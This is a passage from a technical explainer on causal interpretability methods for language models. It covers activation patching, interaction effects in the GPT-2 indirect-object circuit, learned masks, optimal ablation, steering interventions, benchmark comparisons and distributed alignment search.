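The interaction is therefore zero if the output depends linearly on the state, and small if the two inputs produce similar activations. This may be why Vig and colleagues found that direct and indirect effects nearly add up to the total effect in GPT-2, since their edit changed only a profession word. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found very small interactions in Tracr models, which are transformers compiled from short programs and used in some benchmarks. They attribute this to the models being piecewise linear, but the four states must also lie on the same linear piece, since max(A, B) is piecewise linear and can still have an interaction. A method can therefore do well on these models without handling much interaction.

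To measure how much this matters, they ranked attention heads by their noising and denoising scores and computed the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.996 (0.989 in the paper's first version) for subject-verb agreement, where the inputs differ only in grammatical number. For two versions of another task in GPT-2 small, it was 0.919 with similar inputs and 0.509 with less similar ones. In the larger GPT-2 medium, it was as low as 0.15, so the choice between noising and denoising largely determined which heads looked important.

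### The indirect object identification circuit

That other task is indirect object identification (IOI), the earlier example in which John gives an apple and the model has to name Mary as the recipient. Wang and colleagues published a circuit for IOI in GPT-2 small in 2023, and researchers often use this circuit as a reference when testing new methods.

The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads. Three duplicate token heads, two previous token heads and four induction heads detect that John appears twice, and where. Four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) use this information to suppress the repeated name, and three name mover heads copy the remaining name, Mary, to the output. Two negative name movers push the output towards the wrong answer. The other eight are backup name movers, which Wang and colleagues found by disabling all three name movers at once and looking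 for heads whose effect then became noticeable.

The table shows the two scores for some of these heads, averaged over 1,000 input pairs. The corrupted inputs use the same sentences with three new names, so no name is repeated. L9H9 means layer 9, head 9. The ranks in brackets run from most helpful to most harmful.

| Head | Role | Pure effect | Interaction | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
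| L9H9 | Name mover | +2.575 (1st) | −2.281 | +0.294 (12th) |
| L9H6 | Name mover | +1.085 (2nd) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142nd) |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | +0.481 (4th) | −0.368 | +0.113 (20th) |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133rd) | +1.236 | +1.214 (1st) |
| L5H5 | Induction | +0.020 (19th) | +1.062 | +1.082 (2nd) |
| L4H11 | Previous token | +0.001 (62nd) | +0.451 | +0.451 (7th) |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144th) | +0.365 | −1.249 (144th) |

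Restoring L9H9 alone in a corrupted run raises the logit difference more than restoring any other head does, but corrupting it alone in a clean run does little damage. L9H6 is the second most helpful head by pure effect, but noising makes it look like one of the most harmful in the model. These effects are averages over input pairs, and for 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the pure effect is larger than the average.

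### Backup heads and joint effects

Measuring joint effects directly requires patching components at the same time. The cross-interaction of two components is the damage from corrupting both, minus the sum of the damage from corrupting each alone. It is +1 for the two units in max(A, B), because corrupting both causes damage of 1 and corrupting only one causes none.

The task about years, such as 1517, gives a less artificial example. Corrupting the feed-forward block in layer 1 of GPT-2 small lowers the output measure by 0.374, and corrupting the one in layer 2 lowers it by 0.517. Corrupting both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. Each block partly compensates when the other is corrupted, so their separate scores understate their joint effect. The blocks in layers 0 and 1 have a cross-interaction of −0.286, meaning that corrupting both lowers the measure by less than the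 sum of their separate effects. This is what one would expect if the blocks form a chain, because corrupting the first already disrupts the second.

The same analysis applies to backup name movers. When the name movers are intact, corrupting L10H2 lowers the logit difference by only 0.05. Its cross-interaction with the three name movers is +0.26, so once they are corrupted, corrupting L10H2 lowers the logit difference by about 0.31. L11H2 changes from harmful to helpful, since corrupting it raises the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model but lowers it by about 0.24 when the name movers have been corrupted.

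A negative interaction doesn't always identify a backup head. L11H2 responds most strongly to the loss of the name movers but has an interaction of almost exactly zero, whereas L10H10's response to their loss is indistinguishable from zero even though its interaction is clearly negative. A head's interaction measures how its effect depends on everything in the bypass at once, so it can't show which other component is responsible.

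### Why the obvious remedies fail

Ranking heads by their pure effects avoids the interaction. It puts the name movers and most of the backups near the top, but almost none of the heads that detect the repeated name. Those heads send a signal that is useful only if later heads have the original names, and restoring one of them in a corrupted run doesn't bring those names back. By the paper's ranks, the top 26 heads by noising effect include 19 of the heads in the published circuit, and the top 26 by pure effect include 14. Ten circuit heads are in both lists and three are in neither. Those three push towards the wrong answer, so a ranking from most helpful to most harmful puts them at the bottom. Ranking by absolute size would recover them.

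Making the inputs more similar also reduces the interaction. In the version of the task with the correlation of 0.919, the corrupted sentence swaps the two names. Both sentences still repeat a name, so they differ little in what the repetition-detecting heads respond to. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that both rankings would have missed these heads. The two scores agree better because the experiment no longer tests part of the mechanism.

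One could instead patch heads in groups. Pairs are not enough, since L10H2's cross-interaction is 0.15 with L9H9 alone, compared with 0.26 with all three name movers. Larger groups quickly become too numerous to test them all. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, but testing one backup together with three name movers requires sets of four, and there are about 17 million of those. Wang and colleagues could test groups because they already had a hypothesis about which heads belonged together. Their approach also depends on the network having distinct groups, which need not be true of other models or tasks.

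Integrated gradients also fail to identify joint causes. Consider A + B − AB, a smooth version of OR, and AB, a smooth version of AND. Moving both units together from 1 to 0 and averaging the slopes gives each unit a score of −½ in both networks. This improves on a score of zero for OR, but the scores no longer show whether either unit alone is enough or both are necessary.

Only a full search over combinations of components is guaranteed to account for all the interactions, and that is infeasible in a large model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore recommend measuring and reporting the interaction for each component, which takes little compute because it needs only two patched runs per component instead of one. The noising and denoising rankings will largely agree if the interaction is small for every component. If it is large, the ranking depends on the direction of patching, and the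 researcher needs to test groups of components. They also suggest that more selective units, such as directions that represent single concepts, could reduce the interactions, but this isn't guaranteed.

### What a ranking can show about size

A low score shows that a component is dispensable while everything else is intact, but not that all the low-scoring components can be removed together. In the max(A, B) example, A and B each score zero, but they can't both be removed. A circuit made of the top-ranked components can therefore miss some causes of the behaviour. It can also include components it doesn't need, because a component that is useful in the full network may do nothing once the components it works with are left out.

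Corrupting more components does not always do more damage. Corrupting the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowers the logit difference by 4.75, while corrupting all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. The logit difference is therefore 1.07 lower when the other 118 heads are kept clean than when no heads are. This breaks the monotonicity condition under which removing components one at a time is guaranteed to end at a subset-minimal circuit.

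Checking a proposed circuit with the keep and corrupt tests takes only two more runs per input pair. If the behaviour persists in the corrupt test, the ranking missed other causes. A circuit can pass both tests without being the smallest. Proving that it is the smallest requires showing that every smaller set fails, and scores for single components can't show this unless the components' effects are additive.

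## Learning which of the model's own units to include

Mask learning is a compromise between scoring units one at a time and testing every combination. It gives each unit an adjustable switch and trains all the switches together by gradient descent, so whether a unit is worth including depends on which others are switched on.

### Training a mask

Gradient descent cannot adjust a choice between on and off, so the method replaces each choice with a number between 0 and 1. Let h_b and h_s be the values of the units on the base and source inputs, and let m hold one mask value per unit. The network runs on the base input with the mixed state

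ĥ = (1 − m) ⊙ h_b + m ⊙ h_s,

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. A mask value of 0 leaves the unit alone, 1 is an ordinary interchange intervention, and 0.5 puts the unit halfway between its two values. In work on circuits the convention is usually reversed, so that 1 means keeping a component and 0 means corrupting it.

Training repeats three steps: run the network with the mixed state, compute a loss from its output, and move each mask value a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The network's own weights stay frozen. The loss has two terms:

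L(m) = (1/n) Σ error(b, s; m) + λ Σ mᵢ

The first term is the average error over n input pairs, where the error might be the negative log-probability of the answer that the patch should produce. The second penalizes the mask's size with weight λ, so at the best on-off mask, removing any unit must raise the error by at least λ. A mask with fractional values doesn't pick out a set of units, so when training ends, the experimenter rounds every value to 0 or 1 and tests the rounded mask, preferably on new pairs.

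Joint training can find units that patching one at a time misses, as the max(A, B) network shows. Both units are 1 on the base input and 0 on the source input. The aim is to bring the output down to 0, so the output can serve as the error. The loss adds λ for each patched unit, so it is 1 with neither unit patched, 1 + λ with one, and 2λ with both. If λ is below ½, the best mask includes both units, although each scored zero when patched alone. Gradient descent can find this mask by first raising the mask value of whichever unit currently sets the output, then raising both together once they are level. If λ is above ½, the same procedure lowers both mask values to 0.

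A learned mask selects units jointly but keeps the basis fixed, so it still cannot isolate the direction (1, 1)/√2 in the two-neuron network with y = h₁ + h₂.

### Getting back to zeros and ones

That network also shows how rounding can go wrong. Its base state is (3, 1), its source state is (2, 6), and the aim is to move the output from 4 to 8. A mask of 0 on neuron 1 and 0.8 on neuron 2 gives the state (3, 5) and exactly the right output, with a penalty of 0.8λ. The only on-off mask that gives 8 includes both neurons and has a penalty of 2λ, so the fractional mask has a lower training loss. Rounding 0.8 to 1 gives an output of 9, even though the trained mask made neuron 2 look like a perfect mediator by itself.

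The usual remedy is to train on random masks that are often exactly 0 or 1. Louizos and colleagues introduced one way to do this in 2018, to make networks smaller, and De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, applied it to finding neurons. Each unit has a trained number γ, and every training step draws a fresh mask value from what is known as the hard-concrete distribution:

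s = σ((log u − log(1 − u) + γ) / τ)
m = min(1, max(0, s(r − l) + l))

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, σ is the sigmoid function, which squashes any number into that range, and the temperature τ controls how far the values spread towards the ends. The limits l and r lie slightly below 0 and slightly above 1. Stretching s to this wider range and then clipping it produces exact zeros and ones. (The formula as printed in the paper has l and r the other way round, which contradicts its own description of γ.)

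For example, with l = −0.1, r = 1.1 and τ = 1, the mask value m of a unit with γ = 0 is exactly 0 in a twelfth of draws, exactly 1 in another twelfth, and between the two in the rest. At γ = 3, m is exactly 1 about 65% of the time and almost never 0. Gradients can still reach γ because m depends smoothly on γ between these limits. The penalty now adds up each unit's probability of having a nonzero mask value, σ(γ − τ log(−l/r)), instead of the mask values themselves. This sum is the expected number of units in the mask.

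Random sampling doesn't remove the rounding gap entirely, so De Cao and colleagues also limit how often a mask value may fall strictly between 0 and 1. They replace the fixed λ with a limit on the mask's size. Training raises λ while the mask is over the limit and lowers it when the mask is under. The experimenter must still choose the limit, but a size is easier to interpret than a value of λ.

### Masks over neurons and edges

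De Cao and colleagues tested their method on an LSTM (an older kind of language model that reads one word at a time) with 1,300 hidden units. They searched for units that could switch a verb between singular and plural, or a pronoun between "he" and "she". Their method trains the inserted value along with the mask instead of copying it from a source input, and the loss is the probability of the model's preferred word divided by that of the alternative. Intervening only at the subject of the sentence flipped the verb in 88.8% of cases with five units and the pronoun in 95.8% with an average of 5.7. Intervening at every word almost always worked and needed only 3.3 units on average.

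An intervention this strong might disrupt the model's other predictions, so they added a penalty for changes in its predictions at all positions. For verbs, with interventions at every word, the penalty cut the change (KL divergence) from 0.208 to 0.075 and barely affected accuracy. They also compared their relaxation with REINFORCE, which samples on-off masks and learns from how well each one does. REINFORCE took 3.6 hours to find six units with 87.6% accuracy, while the relaxation took half an hour to find about four with 92.3%.

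Later methods keep the switches but change other parts of the set-up. Desiderata-based masking, one of the methods in MIB, inserts values from a source run and trains the mask to make the network's output match the prediction of a high-level causal model. The aim is to find the units that carry a particular variable. Edge pruning (Bhaskar et al., 2024) puts switches on the edges between components and trains them to preserve the model's behaviour with as few edges as possible.

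Uniform gradient sampling (UGS) also works on edges but draws its random values differently. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, give each edge a number θ, the estimated probability that it belongs in the circuit, and set w = θ(1 − θ). In each run, the edge's coefficient α, where 1 means keeping the edge and 0 means replacing its value, is:

- a uniform random number between 0 and 1, with probability w
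- exactly 1, with probability θ − w/2
- exactly 0, with probability 1 − θ − w/2

The average of α is θ. For an edge with θ = 0.5, α is fractional 25% of the time, and for an edge with θ = 0.9, only 9% of the time. Training updates θ with the slope of the loss with respect to α, averaged over the runs in which α was fractional, plus the slope of the size penalty. Most edges are fully on or fully off in any run, so training measures each edge's slope in something close to a real circuit.

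On IOI in GPT-2 small, UGS found a circuit of 385 edges whose output had a KL divergence of 0.220 from the full model's. The smallest comparable circuit from ACDC, the greedy pruning method, had about twice as many edges. UGS also gave a better trade-off between size and error than either attribution patching or a hard-concrete mask over edges, on both IOI and the task about years.

### Learning the replacement value

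A circuit's apparent size depends on what replaces the parts outside it. Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. Deletion removes information that the later layers needed, and only this kind of damage shows that a component was important. Spoofing inserts misleading information, for instance that the sentence is about other people, or a combination of signals that never occurs in normal use.

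Optimal ablation reduces spoofing by replacing a component with the constant that does the least harm:

a* = argmin_a E[ loss(output with the component set to a, original output) ]

Gradient descent finds this constant, starting from the component's average value. No replacement that ignores the input can do better on average, because a random replacement's expected loss is an average of the losses from individual constants, which cannot be lower than the lowest of them. For the median attention head or feed-forward block on IOI, the loss from optimal ablation was 33% of the loss from inserting the average and 11% of the loss from inserting zero.

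UGS can train the constants alongside a mask, so it can learn both what to keep and what to put in place of the rest. For circuits of 1,000 edges on IOI, this reduced the loss by 32% compared with patching from a source input. With trained constants, the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand looks nearly as good as possible for its size. The best circuit of the same size had 29% less loss, whereas under the other kinds of replacement, circuits with fewer edges had 84–85% less. Li and Janson see this difference as evidence that spoofing inflated the earlier measures. Another explanation is that trained constants partly make up for components that the hand-found circuit lacks.

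Replacing a component's output with a constant removes information about the particular input but keeps whatever all the inputs have in common. If a component produces the same output on every prompt in the task, the best constant is that output, so the component counts as unimportant even if the model would fail without it. Interchange interventions have a similar limitation, so a small circuit found by either method covers only the part of the computation that varies within the dataset.

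### Scaling and steering

Some methods train interventions mainly to steer a model's behaviour from the inside, then use the trained intervention to identify the important parts. *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (Stoehr, Du and colleagues, 2024) multiplies each activation vector by 1 + βα, where α is trained separately for each layer and token position, and β sets the direction of the intervention. For example, one prompt says that the capital of Germany is Paris and then asks for the capital of Germany. The intervention should favour "Berlin" when β = 1 and "Paris" when β = −1.

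Their objective has a term for each of three aims:

- **Effective:** at each setting of β, the intended answer's logit exceeds the other's by a chosen margin.
- **Faithful:** the distribution over all tokens stays close to the original, as measured by KL divergence. This is not the faithfulness score used in MIB.
- **Minimal:** the sum of the absolute values of the α's is small, which pushes most of them towards zero.

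Two weights set the trade-off between the aims. Stoehr and colleagues trained interventions with many combinations of these weights and plotted the best trade-offs. For comparison, they also trained steering vectors, which add a vector at each place instead of rescaling the existing one. For one prompt in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, scaling needs 912 trained numbers, compared with 1,459,200 for steering vectors. In GPT-2 small, scaling matched steering vectors on the first two aims and accounted for about 85% of the best trade-offs between effectiveness and minimality. The steering vectors also did noticeably worse on test prompts than on training prompts, and pointed in different directions each time they were refitted.

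Scaling selects whole activation vectors. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, select single neurons in the outputs of attention heads across all layers. Their method, DSI, makes a model perform a task, such as translating a word into French, when the prompt contains no examples of it. According to the second version of the paper, it works as follows:

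1. Average each neuron's activation over prompts with ten worked examples, and subtract its average over prompts with none.
2. Multiply this difference by a gradient to predict how much adding it would raise the right answer's logit, and select the n neurons with the largest predicted effects.
3. Adjust how strongly to push each neuron, recalculate the gradient with the current intervention in place, and keep at most n neurons. Repeat this for up to 50 steps.
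4. Run the search ten times from different starting values.

The limit n replaces a penalty weight. The method recalculates the gradient because changing one neuron can change the slope for another. For example, if the output is A · B and both neurons are 1, each slope is 1, so raising either neuron by 1 adds 1 to the output. Raising A to 2 increases the slope for B to 2, so the method correctly predicts that raising both neurons by 1 adds 3 in total.

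Ernst and colleagues tested DSI on 12 tasks in three open models: Llama 3.2 (3B), Gemma 3 (4B) and Qwen 3 (8B). With 64 neurons, fewer than 0.1% of those in the attention outputs, average accuracy was 0.86 to 0.98, depending on the model and type of task. Without an intervention, it was 0.01 to 0.28. Using the first 64 neurons from step 2, all with the same strength, gave 0.53 to 0.74. The iterative search therefore accounts for much of the gain, and many of the neurons in its final set are not in the initial selection.

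*Causal Activation Steering via Sparse Mediation* (Doan, Le and Nguyen, 2026) reports a less extreme result for CAS-BiPO, which trains a sparse mask for steering. On four behaviours, CAS-BiPO changed 10–30% of the dimensions and was 97–100% as effective as changing all of them.

### Inducing a behaviour and ordinarily producing it

These results show that a few neurons can induce a behaviour, but not that the model ordinarily produces it through those neurons. Ernst and colleagues select neurons solely for their ability to induce the task, and the trained strength can push a neuron well beyond the value it has when the model solves the task from examples. De Cao and colleagues' trained values raise a similar concern, since many of those for "he" and "she" are at the very ends of an LSTM unit's range.

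DSI's results suggest that different sets of neurons can induce the same task. A search confined to one layer, a third of the way through the model, also found effective interventions when it used 64 or more neurons. A set from one layer and a set spread across many layers can both make the model translate into French, but at most one of them could be the smallest set through which the model normally does so.

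To test whether the model ordinarily uses the selected neurons, an experimenter could give it ten worked examples, reset those neurons to their values without examples, and check whether accuracy falls. This is the corrupt test for circuits, and it can miss neurons that have backups. Evidence is stronger when different kinds of intervention agree. Lakretz and colleagues had already identified two of the units that De Cao and colleagues found, numbers 776 and 988, by setting neurons to zero one at a time and measuring how the output changed. Those units therefore matter in normal runs, and changing their values can also flip the verb.

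Ernst and colleagues argue that their selections are not arbitrary either. They ran DSI on AxBench, a benchmark for steering models towards particular concepts in open-ended writing, and found that related concepts tended to share neurons. But 81 neurons appeared in more than 80% of the 256-neuron interventions for 150 varied concepts, so a large part of each set seems to support steered writing in general.

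### Results on a shared benchmark

In MIB, Mueller and colleagues compare masks with exact patching and attribution on equal terms. The table gives CMD, the average distance from perfect faithfulness across circuit sizes, for three combinations of model and task. Qwen-2.5 is a small open model from Alibaba. The last column shows how often a method ranks an edge in a known circuit above one outside it, in a model the team trained to contain that circuit.

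| Method | GPT-2, IOI (CMD) | Qwen-2.5, IOI (CMD) | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice (CMD) | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients, inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
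| UGS mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

Exact patching wins narrowly on GPT-2 but does badly elsewhere, even though the other scores in the table are partly meant to approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this may be because they could only run it on fewer examples, or because it tests each edge separately. The attribution methods win everywhere else, and integrated gradients along the inputs do best on average. Plain attribution beats both versions of integrated gradients on the hardest task, a set of school science questions, where its CMD in Llama 3.1 is 0.18, compared with 0.22 and 0.37.

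The UGS mask doesn't have the best score in any of these comparisons. It does clearly better than exact patching on Qwen and plain attribution on Qwen's version of IOI, but it is well behind attribution on multiple choice. This is disappointing for a method that considers many edges at once. It seems to conflict with Li and Janson's results, but they compared UGS with plain attribution and didn't include integrated gradients. They also looked at the trade-off at particular sizes, while CMD gives very little weight to the smallest circuits, where a good choice of edges matters most. UGS ran out of memory on the larger models and exact patching took too long, so only the methods that need less compute have scores for Gemma and Llama.

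In a follow-up competition on MIB, three teams entered circuit methods. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report gains from combining methods in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. One team, Mondorf and colleagues, averaged the scores from three attribution methods and from edge pruning, which they initialized with attribution scores to save time. Their hybrid had a CMD of 0.04 on Qwen's multiple-choice task, compared with 0.05 for the best single method. The gain was larger on CPR, which is higher for circuits that include helpful components. For IOI in GPT-2, the hybrid had a CPR of 2.43, compared with 1.85 for integrated gradients along the inputs and 2.30 for exact patching.

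Nikankin and colleagues noticed that some edges helped on one sample of the data and hurt on another. They resampled the training data many times and removed edges whose scores kept changing sign. They also fixed the share of helpful edges and replaced greedy selection with an exact optimiser. Together these changes gave a CMD of 0.02 for IOI in GPT-2 and 0.01 in Qwen, and lowered the best score on the easier science questions in Gemma from 0.04 to 0.03. But on multiple choice in Llama 3.1, their CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain attribution. Much of that distance probably comes from circuits that overshot the full model, since their CPR there was 1.22.

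The third team scored whole paths from input to output, which matched the best CMD for IOI in GPT-2 (0.02) but gave 0.57 in Qwen. Many of the winning margins are only 0.01 and have no error bars, so they are weak evidence that one method is better than another. Differences of 0.1 or more are stronger evidence.

### Different runs, different masks

A mask's size depends on the penalty or limit, and usually neither has a natural value. Using REINFORCE, De Cao and colleagues selected 20 units and got 100% accuracy at one limit, and selected six units and got 87.6% at a stricter one. Both answers are legitimate, which is another reason to report results at a range of sizes. The max(A, B) example also shows that a small change in the penalty can remove several units at once when each is useful only with the others.

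Repeated runs with the same settings can select different units. In ten runs searching for the units that switch between "he" and "she", three units appeared every time, and seven others each appeared in 10% to 60% of runs. In the number task, four units appeared in every run and two others appeared in some.

This variation does not necessarily mean that the optimiser failed. A mask trained to preserve the output of the max(A, B) network can end with A or B, depending on where training starts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* lists work showing that a task can have several circuits with no error. A single run would not reveal that there are several.

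Methods without trained masks also produce circuits that vary. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) shows that changing only the order in which ACDC visits attention heads within a layer gives substantially different circuits, and that changing only the names in the IOI sentences alters the circuits from attribution patching. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) attributes much of this variation to the steps after scoring, where small changes in the scores can change which edges are kept.

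Some methods partly reduce this instability. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) tests CEAP, a variant of attribution patching, on four samples of 1,000 examples per task. CEAP's circuits overlapped more across samples than those from integrated gradients and were about as faithful. For image classifiers, *Certified Circuits* (2026) combines results over 1,000 random deletions. Across 40 seeds, any two of its circuits for the same class had an overlap above 0.95, even for the least stable classes. But a stable circuit can still be incomplete, since a method that always selected A in max(A, B) would be perfectly stable and always miss B.

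Seeds may not be the largest source of variation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies choices an analyst could reasonably make, including the type of replacement, the output measure, the size threshold and the wording of the prompt. On one task in one model, the circuits scored 0.27 on a measure of instability, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size. The circuits carried information about the model, but the analyst's choices strongly affected which edges they contained. The study does not single out random seeds as the problem.

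## Learning the directions to swap: distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains the directions it swaps, whereas a mask selects among existing units. It starts with one or more random directions, swaps the state's coordinates along them between two inputs, and adjusts the directions until the network's output matches the prediction of a high-level causal model.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS). Earlier researchers assumed that each variable in the causal model had its own neurons, and they tested candidate sets of neurons one at a time. DAS uses gradient descent instead and lets variables share neurons.

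### The training loop

The experimenter first chooses a site, a variable X of the causal model and a number of directions k. If the state at the site has d numbers, the directions are the columns of a d × k matrix R. Each training example has a base input b and a source input s, and goes through five steps:

1. Run the network on both inputs and record the states h_b and h_s at the site.
2. Replace h_b with h_b + RRᵀ(h_s − h_b).
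3. Run the rest of the network on the base input from this new state.
4. Run the causal model on b with X set to its value on s, which gives a predicted answer y*.
5. Change R slightly so that the network gives y* a higher probability.

Only R changes. The network's weights and the causal model stay as they are.

Take the earlier algorithm, which answers True if both pairs of shapes match or neither does, and let X record whether the first pair matches. Suppose the base input is square, square, triangle, pentagon. Only the first pair matches, so the answer is False. If the source input's first pair doesn't match, swapping in its value of X makes the algorithm treat neither pair as matching, so y* is True. The source input's own answer can be True or False, because the swap should transfer only whether its first pair matches.

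The usual loss is the cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability of the predicted answer:

L(R) = −(1/n) Σ log p_R(y* | b, s)

Here p_R is the network's output distribution after the swap, and the sum runs over n training pairs. IIA can't serve as the loss because it changes only when an answer flips, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. *The Geometry of Metaphor* (2026) uses the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the predicted answer. This loss has no lower limit, so larger effects always reduce it further.

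Geiger and colleagues defined the method with a full d × d rotation Q. They rotated both states, swapped the first k coordinates and rotated back. This gives the same patched state as step 2 if the columns of R are the first k rows of Q, because the swap leaves the other coordinates unchanged. Using the smaller matrix R saves a lot of computation. Geiger and colleagues estimate that two directions in a 512-dimensional state need about 1,000 trained numbers instead of 262,000, and that a full rotation of all the token states in a layer of BERT, an older language model, would need 15.4 billion. *What's in a Name?* (2026), a study of how language models interpret the names of drugs, uses the smaller matrix with a single direction per layer.

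The swap depends on R only through RRᵀ, which stays the same if the k directions are rotated within their span. DAS therefore finds a subspace, and the choice of individual directions inside it is arbitrary.

### Keeping the directions at length one

An ordinary gradient step would change the lengths of R's columns and tilt them towards one another. Length matters because the size of the swap grows with the square of a direction's length. In the two-neuron network, shrinking the direction (0, 1) to a length of √0.8 would multiply neuron 2's effect by 0.8 and make that neuron look like a perfect mediator, as a mask value of 0.8 did.

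The usual solution is to train an unconstrained matrix A and compute R from it with a function that always returns perpendicular columns of length one. Gram–Schmidt is one such function. It rescales the first column of A to length one, then takes each later column in turn, subtracts its components along the columns already processed, and rescales what is left. Gradients pass back through these steps to A. Geiger and colleagues used a built-in function of this kind from the machine-learning library PyTorch.

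In outline, the whole procedure is:

```
A ← random d × k matrix
for each batch of training pairs:
    R ← orthonormalise(A)
    for each pair (b, s) in the batch:
        h_b, h_s ← states at the site on b and on s
        h ← h_b + R Rᵀ (h_s − h_b)
        p ← network's output on b with the site set to h
        y ← causal model's output on b with X taken from s
        loss ← loss − log p[y]
    A ← A − step × (gradient of the average loss)
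choose the site and seed by IIA on tuning pairs
report IIA on held-out pairs
```

### Why one pair is not enough

With two neurons and one direction, R is (cos θ, sin θ), which has length one at every angle, so training only has to find θ. On the first pair, the state goes from (3, 1) to (2, 6), a change of (−1, 5), and the output should rise by 4. The swap changes the output by

(−cos θ + 5 sin θ)(cos θ + sin θ) = 2 − 3 cos 2θ + 2 sin 2θ.

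The first factor is the difference between the two states' coordinates along R. The second is how much the output rises for each unit of movement along R.

This effect is 4 at 45°, the direction (1, 1)/√2, and at 101.3°, the direction (−1, 5)/√26. The second direction runs from the base state to the source state, so swapping along it reproduces the total effect on a single pair in any network. Both angles have zero loss on this pair. If the loss is the squared error, half of all starting angles lead to 45° and the other half to 101.3°.

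A second pair has the same base state and a source state of (6, 2). The state changes by (3, 1), and the output should again rise by 4. The effect of the swap is 2 + cos 2θ + 2 sin 2θ.

| θ | Direction | Effect on pair 1 | Effect on pair 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | Neuron 1 | −1 | 3 |
| 18.4° | (3, 1)/√10 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 45° | (1, 1)/√2 | 4 | 4 |
| 90° | Neuron 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 101.3° | (−1, 5)/√26 | 4 | 0.31 |

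45° also solves the second pair, but 101.3° does not. The second pair has a different false solution at 18.4°, which does not solve the first pair. With both pairs in the loss, 45° is the only minimum, and gradient descent finds it from almost any starting angle.

Adding pairs helps only if their states change in different directions. A pair with a state change of (−2, 10) and a target of 8 doubles both the effect and the target, so 101.3° would fit as well as before. In a layer of 768 neurons, a direction has 767 free angles, and each pair with a numerical target gives one equation. With a few dozen pairs, or thousands that all vary in the same few ways, many directions fit perfectly but are unrelated to the variable.

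### Choosing pairs, sites and seeds

Even varied input pairs can lead to the wrong conclusion about which variable a direction carries. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 small to evaluate (o₁ and o₂) or o₃, where each o is a comparison between two input tokens. At one site, they trained a single direction to carry the final answer and reached an IIA of about 0.78. To see where it failed, they swapped the direction between every pair of inputs in a sample and looked for groups of inputs in which nearly all swaps worked. In one group, o₁ and o₂ were never both true, so the final answer was always o₃. The direction seems to carry o₃, which often equals the final answer.

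A score of 0.78 is about what one would expect from such a direction. If the three comparisons are independent and each is true half the time, swapping only o₃ gives the output predicted for a swap of the whole answer on 81% of random pairs. A middling IIA can therefore come from either a precise match to a different variable or a noisy match to the right one, and the average doesn't distinguish between them.

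The number of pairs varies widely between studies. Geiger and colleagues used 640,000 pairs to train a rotation for a small network, whereas *What's in a Name?* draws 1,024 new ones in each pass through the data. The Metaphor study puts literal states into metaphorical prompts on one step and metaphorical states into literal prompts on the next, so a direction that just pushes every input towards "literal" would fail on half of the examples.

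To choose a site, researchers usually start with whole-state patching, which needs no training. In the Metaphor study, this pointed to the full stop at the end of the sentence, and DAS then searched the states at that token. Li and colleagues instead trained a direction at every candidate layer and token position. According to *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), HyperDAS trains a second network to choose the location.

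Gradient descent can also end in different places depending on its starting values. Geiger and colleagues trained from three random seeds and kept the best run. In the two-neuron example, some runs would end at 45° and others at 101.3° with equally good scores, so comparing the seeds' directions as well as their losses would reveal the problem with a single pair.

Each extra site or seed is another chance to score well by luck, so the pairs used to choose among them shouldn't also be used for the final score. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses separate sets of 1,024 pairs for training, 256 for choosing among three seeds, and 64 for the reported result. The study looked for the carried digit in four-digit addition in two checkpoints of a language model and didn't find it. The swap produced the predicted answer on one of the 64 held-out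 pairs (1.6%) in one checkpoint and eight (12.5%) in the other. These rates were low even though the learned subspaces took up about half of the state's 4,096 dimensions.

The search may have failed because the model does not compute the carry as a separate step, or because it holds the carry at another site or in a form that no linear subspace captures. The optimiser may also have missed a suitable subspace. The scores on the tuning pairs were just as low (3.1% and 9.4%), so the failure did not come from picking a seed that did well on those pairs by luck and then failed to generalise.

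### Several variables in one state

A causal model often has more than one variable at a site. DAS can give each its own block of columns in a single rotation. For two variables with sources s₁ and s₂, the patched state is

h_b + R₁R₁ᵀ(h_s₁ − h_b) + R₂R₂ᵀ(h_s₂ − h_b).

Every column of R₁ is perpendicular to every column of R₂, so neither swap changes the coordinates set by the other. The remaining dimensions keep their base values. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats these dimensions as containing activity that doesn't affect the behaviour. In training, Geiger and colleagues randomly swapped either one variable from one source or both variables, each from a different source. Swapping both checks that the variables can take a combination of values that neither source has.

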